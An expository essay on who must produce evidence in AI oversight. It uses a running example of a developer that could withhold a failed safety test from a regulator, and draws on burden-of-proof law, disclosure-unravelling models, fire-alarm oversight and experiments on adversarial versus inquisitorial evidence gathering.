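# Who Must Produce the Evidence in AI Oversight and Audits

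## Who brings the evidence and what an inattentive overseer misses

Oversight means checking what a person, a company or a machine has done or is about to do, and deciding whether to allow, correct or punish it. Judges, regulators, auditors and the people who supervise AI models all do this, and all of them depend on evidence. The overseer, meaning whoever decides on the evidence, can gather it or wait for the interested parties, those who gain or lose by the decision, to bring it. An overseer with unlimited time, skill and access would probably reach the same decision either way. Real overseers are short of all three, and what they miss depends a good deal on who had to bring the evidence.

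### One bad test result, four arrangements

Suppose a regulator must decide whether a company may release a new AI model. The company has run forty safety tests, and the model passed thirty-nine. In the fortieth, testers asked for help attacking a hospital's computer network, spreading the request over several conversations, and the model's safeguards failed in 31 of 100 attempts. The company keeps a log of that test on its own servers. About a dozen employees know of it.

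In an *inquisitorial regime*, the overseer gathers the evidence. The regulator's staff may demand the company's logs or test the model themselves, and they find a failure if they ask for the right log or happen to try the trick that triggers it. Nobody else has to volunteer evidence, so if the staff never ask for the log, the company can withhold it without breaching any duty.

More often the developer submits a file in support of release, with no opponent present. This is a *one-sided submission*. The file accurately reports the thirty-nine passes, and it looks the same as the file of a company that ran only thirty-nine tests and passed them all.

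If an association of hospitals could also contest the release, this would be an *adversarial regime*, in which parties with opposed interests each bring evidence to the overseer. The hospitals would gain by finding the fortieth test, so they would search the file for gaps, which the regulator would otherwise have to do. But the right to argue before the regulator would not let them search the company's servers, so they could not present logs that the company withheld.

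Someone with no part in the proceeding may also report the failure without being asked. A security researcher might find the same weakness, or an employee might send the regulator the log. Nobody is obliged to do this, so people who know about the failure will report it only if they have more to gain than to lose by telling, and the report helps only if someone at the regulator reads it.

### Two burdens and a default

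Lawyers have long worked on this problem under the name "burden of proof". New York Courts' *What is burden of proof?* (2019) explains that the phrase covers two separate duties. The *burden of production* is the duty to bring evidence on a point; a party that brings none loses on that point. The *burden of persuasion* is the duty to convince the overseer, to a set standard, once the evidence is in. The two burdens can fall on different parties. In some American jurisdictions, according to the evidence textbook chapter *§ 4.05 Key Points*, a defendant who pleads self-defence must first produce some evidence of it, and the prosecution must then disprove it. Common-law systems draw the distinction openly, while civil-law systems usually leave it implicit, according to Prakken and Sartor.

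A law could require an AI company to hand over the results of every test it ran on a model and still leave the regulator to show that the model is too dangerous. It could also require the company to convince the regulator that the model is safe. Any developer can meet a demand for its test results, but a demand for near-certainty that a model is safe might amount to a ban, because nobody yet agrees on what evidence would establish that.

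*Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* (Hay and Spier, 1997) shows that the standard of persuasion does not settle who loses when neither side produces evidence. Even if the plaintiff must show that a claim is more likely true than not, silence can count against the defendant. In the paper's example, the parties dispute whether the defendant was careless. Both hold a videotape that settles the question, and both expect the court to rule for the plaintiff if nobody plays it. When nobody does, the court should conclude that the defendant was careless, since a defendant whom the tape cleared would have played it. This reasoning is called an *adverse inference*, and it holds whether the court demands 1 percent certainty or 99.

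Hay and Spier then build a small model of litigation. In it, the party with the burden of production presents the evidence if and only if the evidence is favourable, and the other party never presents anything. A court that wants to spend as little as possible on evidence can therefore compare two expected costs. Write *p* for the probability that the plaintiff's claim is true, *C* for the plaintiff's cost of proving it and *D* for the defendant's cost of disproving it. The plaintiff should carry the burden if

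*p* × *C* < (1 − *p*) × *D*.

Suppose the hospitals are the plaintiff, claiming that the model is unsafe. If one model in ten is unsafe, the hospitals should carry the burden under the formula unless their evidence costs more than nine times as much as the developer's. Without access to the company's servers, they may well face costs above that threshold or be unable to get the evidence at any price, in which case the developer should carry the burden.

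The model's argument for making developers submit evidence rests on assumptions that don't hold in the AI example. Hay and Spier assume that both parties have access to the evidence and know what it contains. They also assume that the court sees all of the evidence or none of it, because if one party presents a misleading selection, the other will supply the rest. Without an opponent who has the rest, a developer can meet its burden by presenting only the thirty-nine passes. The formula also counts the cost of presenting evidence but not the cost of a wrong decision, because in the model, evidence always settles the point once presented.

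A burden of production does not itself give a party access to evidence, so a party can have a duty to produce evidence it has no means of getting. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, stress that separate procedural rules determine whether a party can obtain the information it needs, and that AI companies often hold that information.

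A burden of production applies within a proceeding, where somebody eventually decides. The *default rule* is broader because it determines what happens if the overseer receives nothing or does nothing. Suppose a company has a bad test result on its servers but files nothing, and the regulator, short of staff, makes no enquiries. If the law permits release unless the regulator objects, the model is released on the planned day, but if the law requires the regulator's approval first, the model is held back.

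The United States government chose something close to the first default in June 2026. Executive Order 14409 set up a framework under which developers can give the government access to certain frontier models (the most capable ones) before release. The access period is up to 30 days, according to the law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). The framework is voluntary, which the legal news service JURIST calls "key" in *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026). *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, from the law firm Alston & Bird, notes that the order expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements. A developer that offers the government nothing may therefore still release its model.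 The practice may have changed since then. By October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, described the administration's framework as licensing in all but name. The administration had not published it, so outsiders could not check even which models it covered.

A single law can also treat the developer's silence and the regulator's silence in opposite ways. For example, a statute might bar release until the developer files its results, then allow it 30 days after filing unless the regulator objects. Anyone who checks only whether filing is compulsory will mistake this for a strict regime, because they will miss that the model can be released if the regulator does nothing.

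Defaults also determine who suffers when the overseer neglects the job. If the law forbids release without approval, the developer loses money while it waits and keeps pressing the regulator for a decision. If release is allowed by default, the harm falls on people who don't yet know they have anything to complain about. A refusal default also means that an understaffed regulator will hold up safe models along with dangerous ones. And it protects people only when no evidence has been submitted. Once the overseer has the thirty-nine passes, the outcome depends on how well somebody reads them.

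### How an overseer misses the fortieth test

An inattentive overseer can fail in several ways, and the remedies differ. Some officials never open the file. If a system is released unless the official objects, the developer has no need to hide anything from such an official, who would miss the full log even if it were on the first page. It helps to block release unless the official approves it, or to require a decision with reasons by a deadline.

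An official who reads the summary and skips the annexes can approve a model even when the developer has disclosed everything, including a failed test on page 412. Longer submissions make this worse, so a rule that demands more documents can leave the overseer knowing less. A required summary of adverse results would help, as would an opponent who finds the failed test and points it out.

A third official reads every page carefully and still does not notice that a test is missing. Reading more carefully would not help, because the log of that test is not in the file. The official needs an independent way to know what the file should contain, such as a list of compulsory tests or a register in which the company had to enter each test before running it. Without one, the official has to hear from somebody who knows about the fortieth test.

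The company's conduct also varies. A company that submits 39 true results and leaves out the fortieth has made an *incomplete disclosure*. A *deceptive disclosure* is evidence that is false, altered or arranged to mislead, as when the company records 31 failures as 3, or reruns the test until the model passes and reports only the last run. The two overlap, because a well-chosen omission can mislead as much as a false statement. A checker can compare a false figure with the original log or a fresh run of the test, but there is nothing to compare for an omitted result. Spot checks of the submitted results may therefore catch a company that falsifies results but miss one that only omits them.

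### Police patrols and fire alarms

Political scientists have studied the same problem in the United States Congress, which has to oversee far more government agencies than its members can watch. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) disputed earlier observers' view that the scarcity of direct monitoring showed Congress had lost control. It distinguished two styles of oversight, and the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) still teaches this distinction to legislators and their staff.

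In *police patrol* oversight, Congress examines a sample of what agencies do, on its own initiative, to find violations and discourage others. The Congressional Research Service cites annual budget hearings as an example. In *fire alarm* oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and organised groups examine agency decisions, complain of violations and seek a remedy. The Service's example is from 2014, when news organisations and an inspector general reported long waits for care at veterans' hospitals and the deaths of veterans on the waiting lists. Congress then investigated and passed legislation.

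In a later article, *Abdication or Delegation?*, McCubbins argues that legislators prefer alarms out of self-interest. Members of Congress do not have to spend time looking for trouble, and they can claim credit for fixing problems they know constituents care about, whereas a patrol may turn up a problem that no voter minds. McCubbins also argues that alarms tend to secure better compliance. On this account, a legislator needs only enough information to judge whether an agency is serving the legislator's interests, and can leave the technical detail to others.

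An overseer can rely on alarms only if someone has set them up. McCubbins points to the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which obliges agencies to announce what they are considering, invite comments, deal explicitly with the evidence and make records available. Interested groups can then learn of a planned decision in time to object. The design of these procedures also determines who can afford to object, because, as McCubbins notes, elaborate procedures with strict tests of evidence favour groups with money for representation.

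The main difficulty with relying on alarms is that someone must see the harm before they can raise one. Veterans knew they were waiting, but the patients of a hospital that a criminal might attack next year with an AI model's help know nothing about a test log, and before the model is released there are no victims. McCubbins concedes that members of Congress don't suffer politically when scattered groups fail to take part, even if those groups' interests are at stake. That suits a legislator who wants to be re-elected, but it leaves a gap in a system meant to catch the fortieth test.

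People who notice an overseer's errors may report only the ones that hurt them. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) draws on work by Canice Prendergast about officials who hand out benefits. A client complains when an official refuses a benefit, but never when the official wrongly grants one. Release decisions have the same bias, because a developer will protest a wrongful refusal and keep quiet about a wrongful approval. A regulator that learns only from complaints will therefore hear mostly that it is too strict.

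An overseer must also decide whom to believe, because those who raise alarms have a stake in the decision. Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, warns that their reports "are not necessarily credible". Discussing a model by Arthur Lupia and McCubbins, Bawn says a source can be believable if it gives something up to make the report, faces a penalty for lying, or is known to want what the overseer wants. Overseers can also start to ignore alarms that come too often. Cameron and Gordon describe research on appeal courts in which a dissenting judge with extreme views signals for review so often that the higher court stops listening. In their own analysis of elections, an alarm from a challenger can inform voters well, provided that voters can verify it with almost no effort or expense. By that standard, an employee who attaches the log helps a busy regulator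 far more than one who writes only that the company is hiding something.

Patrols, by contrast, can find harms that no outsider sees, but only while the overseer is paying attention and has access. The one-sided submission does not fit either description well, since the regulator does not go out to look for problems and no injured party complains. Much AI oversight takes this form, including the *safety case*, a developer's structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

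Five questions make it possible to compare arrangements as different as a courtroom and a bug bounty, which is a reward for reporting flaws:

- Who must produce the evidence, and what does that party lose by bringing none?
- Who controls access to it?
- What happens if the overseer receives nothing, or receives a file and does nothing?
- Who gains by exposing an omission, and can that person see enough to notice one?
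- What did the arrangement catch, and what did it miss? The second half is always harder to answer, because the omissions on record are the ones that somebody eventually exposed.

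## Voluntary disclosure to a reader who may not notice silence

In Hay and Spier's videotape example, a court that sees no tape can still infer what is on it. Milgrom's earlier paper, *Good News and Bad News* (1981), applies this reasoning to a party that alone decides what to show. It concludes that under certain conditions the party discloses everything, even though no law requires it to, and it credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument. If those conditions held for AI developers, a regulator could leave disclosure voluntary and distrust any developer that kept quiet.

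### How silence unravels

Film studios usually show a new film to critics before release, but sometimes they don't. *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2013) uses this practice to illustrate the argument. Suppose a film's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, the studio knows it, and the studio earns more the better people think the film is. Suppose also that studios withhold every film below 50. Moviegoers who understand this will estimate an unreviewed film's quality at 25, the average of the withheld group. Any studio withholding a film above 25 would then do better to show it. Once those studios show their films, the withheld group runs only from 0 to 25 and its average falls to 12.5, so studios with films above 12.5 have a reason to show theirs too. The same thing happens at any cutoff,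 until only the worst film stays hidden. Economists call this *unravelling*.

Milgrom's proof is shorter and more general. In it, a salesman knows facts about a product and earns a commission that rises with the amount sold. He may report any fact, conceal it or describe it vaguely, but he may not lie. The buyer takes the salesman's motives into account, so if the salesman says the product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer may infer that it does not exceed it by much.

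The salesman can always disclose everything, so he will never choose a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate than the full truth would. The buyer's estimates are therefore never too low. But a buyer who understands the salesman's strategy must be right on average, so the estimates can never be too high either. Whatever the salesman reports, the buyer ends up with the same estimate as under full disclosure. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is as bad as the report allows, an attitude Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism."

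The proof requires that the salesman cannot forge evidence. Milgrom suggests that product demonstrations or truth-in-advertising laws might ensure this. A later model by Sanchirico, in *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, relaxes the requirement. In this model, the cost of producing evidence depends on how the party has behaved, and the law sets the party's fine according to the evidence presented. Sanchirico concludes that evidence nobody can falsify is unlikely to be the best choice for such a system, even when it is available. For deterrence, it may be enough that good evidence costs a careless company more to produce than it costs a careful one.

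The reader must also know that the party holds the evidence. Milgrom acknowledges that the model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." A regulator who sees thirty-nine passed tests can't verify that the developer didn't also run a fortieth. Some developers never ran one, and a regulator who assumed the worst about all of them would punish honest companies along with the one hiding a failure. If the regulator instead assumes that nothing is hidden, the company with the failure benefits too. Developers may even prefer not to run a test they expect to fail. Milgrom suggests studying the case where the buyer can't verify how many facts the salesman has, but doesn't explore it.

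Complete unravelling also requires disclosure to be free. Suppose showing a film to critics costs a studio as much as a 5-point drop in perceived quality would. A studio with a film of quality 10 then nets 5 by showing it. If every film below 10 stays hidden, withholding also gives 5, because the hidden films average 5. The unravelling therefore stops there, and the worst tenth of films remain unreviewed. Moviegoers judge these films correctly on average but can't tell which are worse than others.

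Finally, somebody has to read what the party discloses. Milgrom's game has another stable outcome, in which the buyer ignores every report, so the salesman says nothing useful, and neither can gain by changing course alone. Milgrom rules this out because it seems unreasonable for a buyer to ignore even very precise information. It is easier to imagine a regulator ignoring such information when it has too few staff to read its files.

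Milgrom analyses a buyer who can take in only some of the salesman's facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, as many as the buyer can absorb, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. Similarly, an official with time for ten of forty test results would see the developer's best ten. An official who remembered that the developer had chosen them would not be fooled, but would still not learn whether the other thirty were nearly as good or disastrous.

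### When an opponent can replace scepticism

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) found that competition between parties with different interests brings out all the relevant facts only in some circumstances, though many people expect it to do so generally. A decision-maker who reasons strategically, and knows both the relevant variables and what the parties want, may not need competition, because by the unravelling argument a sceptical reader can learn the facts from one interested party. A decision-maker without those advantages may go wrong even when several parties compete.

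A sceptic needs considerable knowledge. An official who has never heard of attacks spread over several conversations will not wonder why the file contains no test of them. The official must also know which result the developer wants. A company might want a high score for hacking skill when it sells a model to security firms and a low one when a regulator is deciding whether the model is too dangerous to release, so an omission that is suspicious in one setting could be innocent in the other.

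If the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, however, Milgrom and Roberts find that the decision-maker needs less prior knowledge and strategic sophistication. The encyclopedia article *Paul Milgrom* gives the conditions for a naive decision-maker who chooses among the decisions that the parties suggest. Both parties must have the same information and be able to prove the truth, and one of them must prefer the decision that the naive decision-maker would reach with all the facts. Then, whenever the decision-maker is about to choose wrongly, one party has the motive and the evidence to prevent it. The decision-maker must consider what the parties present but need not think about what they have left out. Adversarial courts rest partly on this idea, as do proposals to have AI models debate each other before a human judge.

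The hospitals opposing the AI model's release satisfy only half of these conditions. They want the regulator to know about the fortieth test, but they do not have the log. A rival developer might have the expertise to suspect the weakness, but if its own model has the same one, both developers have an interest in keeping it from the regulator, even though they compete for customers. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that when interests are not opposed in the right way, a decision-maker needs both competition and sophisticated scepticism.

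### How much partial attention leaves hidden

Real overseers fall between the perfect sceptic and the naive reader because they notice some silences and miss others. A small example, not taken from these papers, quantifies the difference. Suppose a model's safety quality *q* is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The developer knows *q*, can prove it without effort or expense, and wants the reader's estimate to be as high as possible. If the developer stays silent, the reader notices with probability *a* and draws the correct adverse inference. If the reader does not notice, they assume *q* is 1/2, the average for all models.

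Suppose every developer with quality below some threshold *t* conceals it. The concealed models have an average quality of *t*/2, which is what a reader who notices the silence will infer. A silent developer can therefore expect an estimate of

*a* × *t*/2 + (1 − *a*) × 1/2.

A developer exactly at the threshold gets *t* by disclosing and must do equally well by staying silent. Setting the two equal and solving for *t* gives

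*t* = (1 − *a*)/(2 − *a*).

If the reader always notices silence (*a* = 1), no developer conceals, which is Milgrom's result. If the reader notices half the time, the worst third of developers conceal, and if the reader never notices, the worst half do. Even a reader who notices nine silences in ten leaves one developer in eleven with a reason to conceal. With *a* = 0.5, the silent developers have an average quality of 1/6, but the reader's average estimate of their quality is 1/3, twice the true average.

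Now suppose a rival exposes concealment with probability *p*, whatever the model's quality, and the reader always notices the rival's report and learns *q* from it. The threshold does not move, because an exposed developer gets the estimate it would have received by disclosing and so loses nothing by trying to hide. The rival does reduce the share of models whose quality stays hidden, from *t* to (1 − *p*)*t*. With *a* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.6, a third of developers conceal, and the quality of 13.3 percent of all models stays hidden.

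Developers start to disclose unprompted only if exposure costs them something extra. Let *F* be a penalty for concealment, measured on the same scale as quality. A developer now hides only if the expected gain from going unexposed exceeds the expected penalty, and the threshold becomes

*t* = [1 − *a* − 2*pF*/(1 − *p*)]/(2 − *a*),

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. With *a* = 0.5, a much weaker rival who exposes one concealment in five, backed by a penalty of 0.5, halves the threshold to 1/6. Four-fifths of those concealments go unexposed, which is again 13.3 percent of all models.

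| Reader notices silence (*a*) | Rival exposes (*p*) | Penalty (*F*) | Developers who conceal | Models that stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | none | none | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 0.5 | none | none | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0 | none | none | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | none | 33.3% | 13.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 16.7% | 13.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1/6 | 0% | 0% |

An overseer who mainly fears the very worst models should prefer the strong rival without a penalty to the weak rival with one, even though both arrangements leave 13.3 percent hidden. Among the worst sixth of models, the strong rival misses 40 percent and the weak rival misses 80 percent. The penalty persuades developers of mediocre models to disclose, but those with the worst models still have enough to gain by hiding. Adding a modest penalty to the strong rival would be better still. At *p* = 0.6, a penalty of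 1/6 is enough to end concealment, while the weak rival would need a penalty of 1, as large as the whole quality scale.

These figures depend on the reader always noticing the rival's report. If the reader overlooks half of the reports, a rival with *p* = 0.6 has the same effect as one with *p* = 0.3, and the hidden share without a penalty rises from 13.3 to 23.3 percent. The figures also depend on exposure being equally likely at every level of quality. A rival who finds only obvious faults would miss the subtle failures that a developer can most easily keep to itself.

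An overseer can also get the effect of perfect attention without a rival by publishing a list of required test results and failing any submission that omits one. A clerk or a simple program can compare the file with the list. A developer that leaves out a listed result is then certain to be refused, instead of having a chance at 1/2, so for that item the rule works as if *a* were 1. The overseer also no longer needs to know whether the developer holds the evidence, because a developer that never ran the test fails just like one that ran it and hid the result.

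The rule does not change *a* for anything not on the list. If the list requires a test in which the request to attack a hospital is spread over several conversations, the developer has to file the fortieth log, but if it requires only "tests of hacking assistance", the thirty-nine passes may satisfy it. In effect, the regulator's attention is now needed earlier, when somebody has to think of the test and write it down. The rule also does not ensure that the developer's filings are true or that anyone understands them.

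### Laboratory readers are too trusting

The example treats *a* as given, but an experiment can measure whether people discount silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a game between a sender, who knew a secret number and could reveal it or say nothing, and a receiver, who had to guess it. Senders earned more when receivers guessed high, and receivers earned more when they guessed accurately. Unravelling predicts that senders will reveal every number except perhaps the lowest, but they revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones.

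How much senders withheld was strongly related to what they expected receivers to do, and those expectations were accurate on average. The worked example likewise assumes that developers know how often the reader will notice silence when they choose what to hide. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. When experimenters told players the true number after every round, play moved towards the unravelling prediction.

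Few overseers get feedback like that. A receiver in the laboratory learned within a minute or so what the silence had concealed, and could use that in the next round. A regulator who approves a model with a missing test may learn of the omission years later, after an accident, or never. Most of the time, the regulator is in the same position as the players who got no feedback, who trusted silence too much.

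Feedback helped much less when senders could make the number hard to work out instead of withholding it. *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018) required senders to report truthfully but let them choose how complicated to make the report. The computer drew a secret number from 1 to 10. The sender chose how many whole numbers the report would contain, from 1 to 20, and the computer generated numbers, some of them negative, that added up to the secret number. A report with only one number gave the answer directly. The receiver had 60 seconds to guess. The main sessions had 294 participants, who played 30 rounds each, switched between the two roles at random and learned the secret number after every round.

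The unravelling argument also applies here. If receivers treated a long report as a bad sign, every sender with a number above 1 would keep the report short. Yet senders used five or fewer numbers less than half the time, even in the second half of the session. When the secret number was 1 or 2, most chose the maximum length of 20. When it was 9 or 10, most simply gave the number.

Senders with low secret numbers earned more by being obscure, because receivers guessed too high. Receivers overestimated a 1 by 1.18 on average and a 2 by 0.94. The median guess was correct for every secret number, so a minority of large errors produced the bias. On the paper's measure, senders with a 2 earned about 71 percent more than they would have if unravelling had worked.

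The receivers did learn something about medium and long reports, where the gap between their earnings and the most they could have earned shrank from about 18 percent in the early rounds to about 13 percent in the late ones. But the senders were learning too, and made their reports on the lowest numbers longer as the session went on.

Most of the receivers understood why a sender would write a long report. After the last round, the experimenters asked what the average secret number had been behind reports of 16 to 20 numbers. The average answer was 2.5, below the true average of 3.6. During the game, however, participants had guessed 4.2 on average when they faced such reports. They seem to have been rightly suspicious of long reports in general but failed to apply that suspicion to the report in front of them.

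Jin and colleagues suggest that overconfidence accounts for part of this. Someone who hurriedly adds up twenty numbers and gets 7 should doubt the sum, because senders with a 7 rarely send twenty numbers. About a third of those who took an arithmetic test afterwards overestimated how well they had done. By the researchers' measure, only 12.6 percent of participants were naive about senders' motives. A statistical model with that much naivety could explain why receivers overestimated middling numbers only when the researchers added overconfidence at the level they had measured.

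The participants added up small integers for modest sums, and all were 25 or younger, so their behavior may not match that of an overseer reading a safety file. Still, their task was easier than reading most disclosures, and they knew exactly what the sender wanted. Jin and colleagues mention General Electric's annual filing for 2014, which ran to 257 pages. An official who draws a reassuring conclusion from such a document has reason to doubt it, because the official may have misread the document and the company may have had a reason to make it hard to read. Expertise may not help much either. University of South Florida's *Complex disclosures can backfire, even for sophisticated investors* (2026) describes research in which investors may rationally ignore complicated disclosures.

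The regulator's list of required results has a limited effect, because a developer can supply every item in a form that nobody will digest. Jin and colleagues point out that companies subject to mandatory disclosure often still choose its content or format, and cite studies in which firms gamed the definition of a required statistic or neglected whatever they did not have to report. The list therefore needs to specify the form of each result as well as its subject. For example, it could require a single failure rate on the first page, calculated by a method the regulator sets.

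### Films that critics could not see

Evidence from outside the laboratory points in the same direction, though less firmly. Brown and colleagues studied all 1,414 films that opened in more than 600 American cinemas between 2000 and 2009. Studios had withheld 163 of them from critics before release. Critics later rated these films about 32 points lower than the others on a 100-point percentile scale. Withholding a film was therefore a sign of low quality, and moviegoers had a decade to learn this.

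Many moviegoers apparently did not draw the full adverse inference when studios withheld a film from critics. *To Review or Not to Review?* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2012) covers 1,303 films. Those withheld from critics earned 10 to 30 percent more at the domestic box office than reviewed films of similar quality, after allowing for things such as budget, advertising and genre. If moviegoers had drawn the full inference, there should have been no difference.

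The simplest explanation is that some moviegoers assumed an unreviewed film was of average quality, as the inattentive reader does in the worked example. The 2013 study models this by assuming that people reason only a few steps ahead. A moviegoer at the lowest level thinks studios withhold films from critics at random. A studio one step ahead will then withhold every film of below-average quality, the worst half, as in the example with *a* = 0.

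Studios choose which films to withhold, so the premium may arise because they pick films whose audiences would have come whatever the critics wrote. Brown and colleagues warn that the relationship may not be causal, and think that a critically acclaimed film would probably not have earned more if its studio had withheld it. The premium was clear only from 2006 to 2009. The estimate for 2000 to 2005 was smaller and could have been due to chance.

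Two further findings make the inattention explanation more plausible. Fans rated withheld films lower than the critics' scores predicted, which suggests they had expected something better. An earlier draft of *To Review or Not to Review?*, with 856 films, found a 15 percent premium in American cinemas but none in foreign markets or DVD sales. By the time a film reaches those markets, people have usually had a chance to hear that it is bad. If studios were only picking films with loyal audiences, one might expect the premium to appear in DVD sales too.

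Critics reliably expose concealment, as a rival would, because nobody can stop them from buying a ticket. But average critics' scores for withheld films appeared on the Monday after release, too late to affect the opening weekend. A studio that earns most of its premium from withholding a film by Sunday night has little to fear from an accurate review on Monday, and an AI developer could see a report published after its model's release in a similar way.

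Studios withheld only about 6 percent of films from critics from 2000 to 2005, which is puzzling if hiding a bad film pays. The low figure suggests that studios overestimated how suspicious moviegoers were. It rose to about 18 percent in 2006 to 2009, and Brown and colleagues think studios may have been learning how little moviegoers infer from a missing review. If so, the early figure was low because studios were cautious, not because audiences were alert. A regulator that rarely catches a company hiding results should likewise be slow to conclude that its own alertness is the reason.

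## Courts run by the parties and courts run by the judge

A regulator who too readily takes silence to mean that nothing is wrong could listen to someone who benefits from exposing what was left unsaid, or could look for the evidence directly. Courts have long done both. Judges in common-law countries such as the United States mostly leave the evidence to the two sides, while judges in civil-law countries such as France take a larger part in finding it.

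### How evidence reaches the judge

In a common-law trial, each side's lawyers choose which witnesses and documents to present, and challenge what the other side presents. *Rent-Seeking Through Litigation* (Parisi, 2002) describes the judge as a passive decision-maker who rules only on what the parties bring.

Most of the searching happens before trial, in a phase called *discovery*. Lawyers question the other side's potential witnesses and inspect relevant documents in its files. In a complicated business case, they may have to review thousands of documents, which can take weeks or months of work, sometimes spread over years. Evidence that a party has not gathered and disclosed by trial is often inadmissible. Both sides collect much more than they will use because nobody knows which items will matter.

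Discovery is expensive, but unlike voluntary disclosure, it can force a party to hand over documents that hurt its own case. If the hospitals in the AI example sued the developer, they could demand its test logs, though they might have to fight to get them. Party-run courts therefore depend on legal compulsion as well as rivalry between the parties.

A civil-law judge decides the order of the evidence, often does most of the questioning of witnesses, and can seek further evidence without a party's request. The judge holds several hearings instead of one continuous trial, and tells the parties at these hearings which questions remain open. This saves the parties from paying to prove points that no longer matter, but it also gives them less reason to explore questions the judge has not thought of.

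The two systems are more alike in practice than this suggests. Parisi cites the legal scholars Hazard and Taruffo, who observe that civil-law judges depend heavily on the parties for evidence, and that common-law judges can make their own enquiries but rarely do. The models and experiments that follow compare purer versions of the two systems than any real court uses.

### Who searches harder

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, use incentives to explain why anyone would pay two people to argue opposite cases when one person could investigate both. In their model, a decision-maker can move in one direction, move in the other, or keep the status quo. There may be evidence for either move, but if both kinds are found, they cancel out and the status quo remains. The decision-maker cannot watch investigators search and can pay them only according to the final decision.

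Suppose each search costs the investigator 1 and succeeds with probability 0.3. An advocate wins a prize if their own search succeeds and the opponent's fails, which happens with probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A prize of about 4.8 is just enough to make searching worthwhile, and the decision-maker pays the two advocates a total of 2 on average.

The decision-maker has to pay a single neutral investigator for changing the status quo, because an investigator who does nothing leaves it in place. One search produces a change with probability 0.3, and two searches with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. The second search adds only 0.12 because its evidence sometimes cancels the evidence from the first. The prize must therefore rise to about 8.3, and the average payment to 3.5. If each search succeeds half the time, the second adds nothing, and no prize of this kind will persuade a neutral investigator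 to make both. An investigator on such a contract who found evidence for both sides would also earn more by hiding the evidence for one of them.

The result depends on how investigators are paid and what they care about. In *Partisan Advocates*, Kim (2014) extends the analysis to contracts that reward the information itself, and argues that partisan agents are cheaper to hire than impartial ones. But some people search carefully because they want the right answer, and a model of prizes cannot measure how many people do this.

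In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) studied this question with 104 first-year law students. In the invented case, a man had stabbed his friend with a piece of glass after the friend knocked him down, and the issue was whether this was self-defence. The students bought facts about the case with points over five rounds, and each extra fact required more points than the last. They believed that any points left over would increase their pay.

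The experimenters told half of the students to act for a client, with pay that depended partly on the verdict. They told the other half to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. They also controlled what the students found, so that 25, 50 or 75 percent of the facts favoured the student's side.

The partisans bought more facts than the neutral students only when the facts were against them. With 25 percent of the facts in their favour, partisans bought an average of 24.5 facts if they thought the other lawyer was neutral and 27.5 if they thought the other lawyer was partisan. Neutral students in the same two situations bought 19.0 and 21.5. When the facts were balanced or favourable, the experimenters found no significant difference between the two groups. The judge did not receive more distinct facts from two partisans than from two neutrals.

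This supports the adversarial system less strongly than Dewatripont and Tirole's model would suggest, but it indicates where the extra effort comes from. A developer with thirty-nine passed tests is ahead and has little reason to look for problems, while the hospitals, which are behind, are likely to keep looking.

### What each side shows the judge

The students also chose which facts to pass on to the judge. Partisans sent almost nothing that hurt their client, while neutrals passed on nearly the same mix of facts they had found. Lind and colleagues then paired students to see what a judge would have received from both lawyers.

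| Lawyers | Favourable share of facts found | Favourable share shown to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Two neutrals | 50% | about 50% |
| Two neutrals | 25% | about 25% |
| Two partisans | 50% | about 50% |
| Two partisans | 25% | about 36% |
| One partisan, one neutral | 25% | about 33% |
| One partisan, one neutral | 50% | 60% |
| One partisan, one neutral | 75% | 88% |

*In the last three rows, the share is the one that favours the partisan's client.*

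When two partisans found balanced facts, their omissions cancelled out. When the facts were lopsided, the weaker side had bought more of them and so had more favourable ones to present. Lind and colleagues see some value in this when the first facts found are unrepresentative, because two partisans partly correct the error, while two neutrals pass it on. If the facts are representative, though, the judge will underestimate the stronger case.

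When a partisan lawyer faced a neutral one, the partisan gained regardless of the facts. The neutral lawyer reported honestly, but this did not make up for what the partisan left out. Regulatory staff could end up in the same position if they write a balanced summary of their own findings and set it beside the developer's file.

*Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) treats the two kinds of court as two ways of estimating a number. In the adversarial court, each party produces its most favourable piece of evidence, and the court bases its estimate on those two extremes. The inquisitorial court averages a neutral sample.

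It is easy to imagine that the average must be better, since it uses everything. But suppose that the evidence consists of ten independent draws from a uniform distribution on 0 to 1, so that every value in that range is equally likely, and that the court wants to estimate the centre, 1/2. For *n* draws, the midpoint of the lowest and highest has a variance of

1/[2(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)],

which is 1/264 for ten draws. The average has a variance of 1/(12*n*), or 1/120. Both estimates are right on average, but the court that sees only the two items chosen by partisans has less than half the variance of the court that sees all ten.

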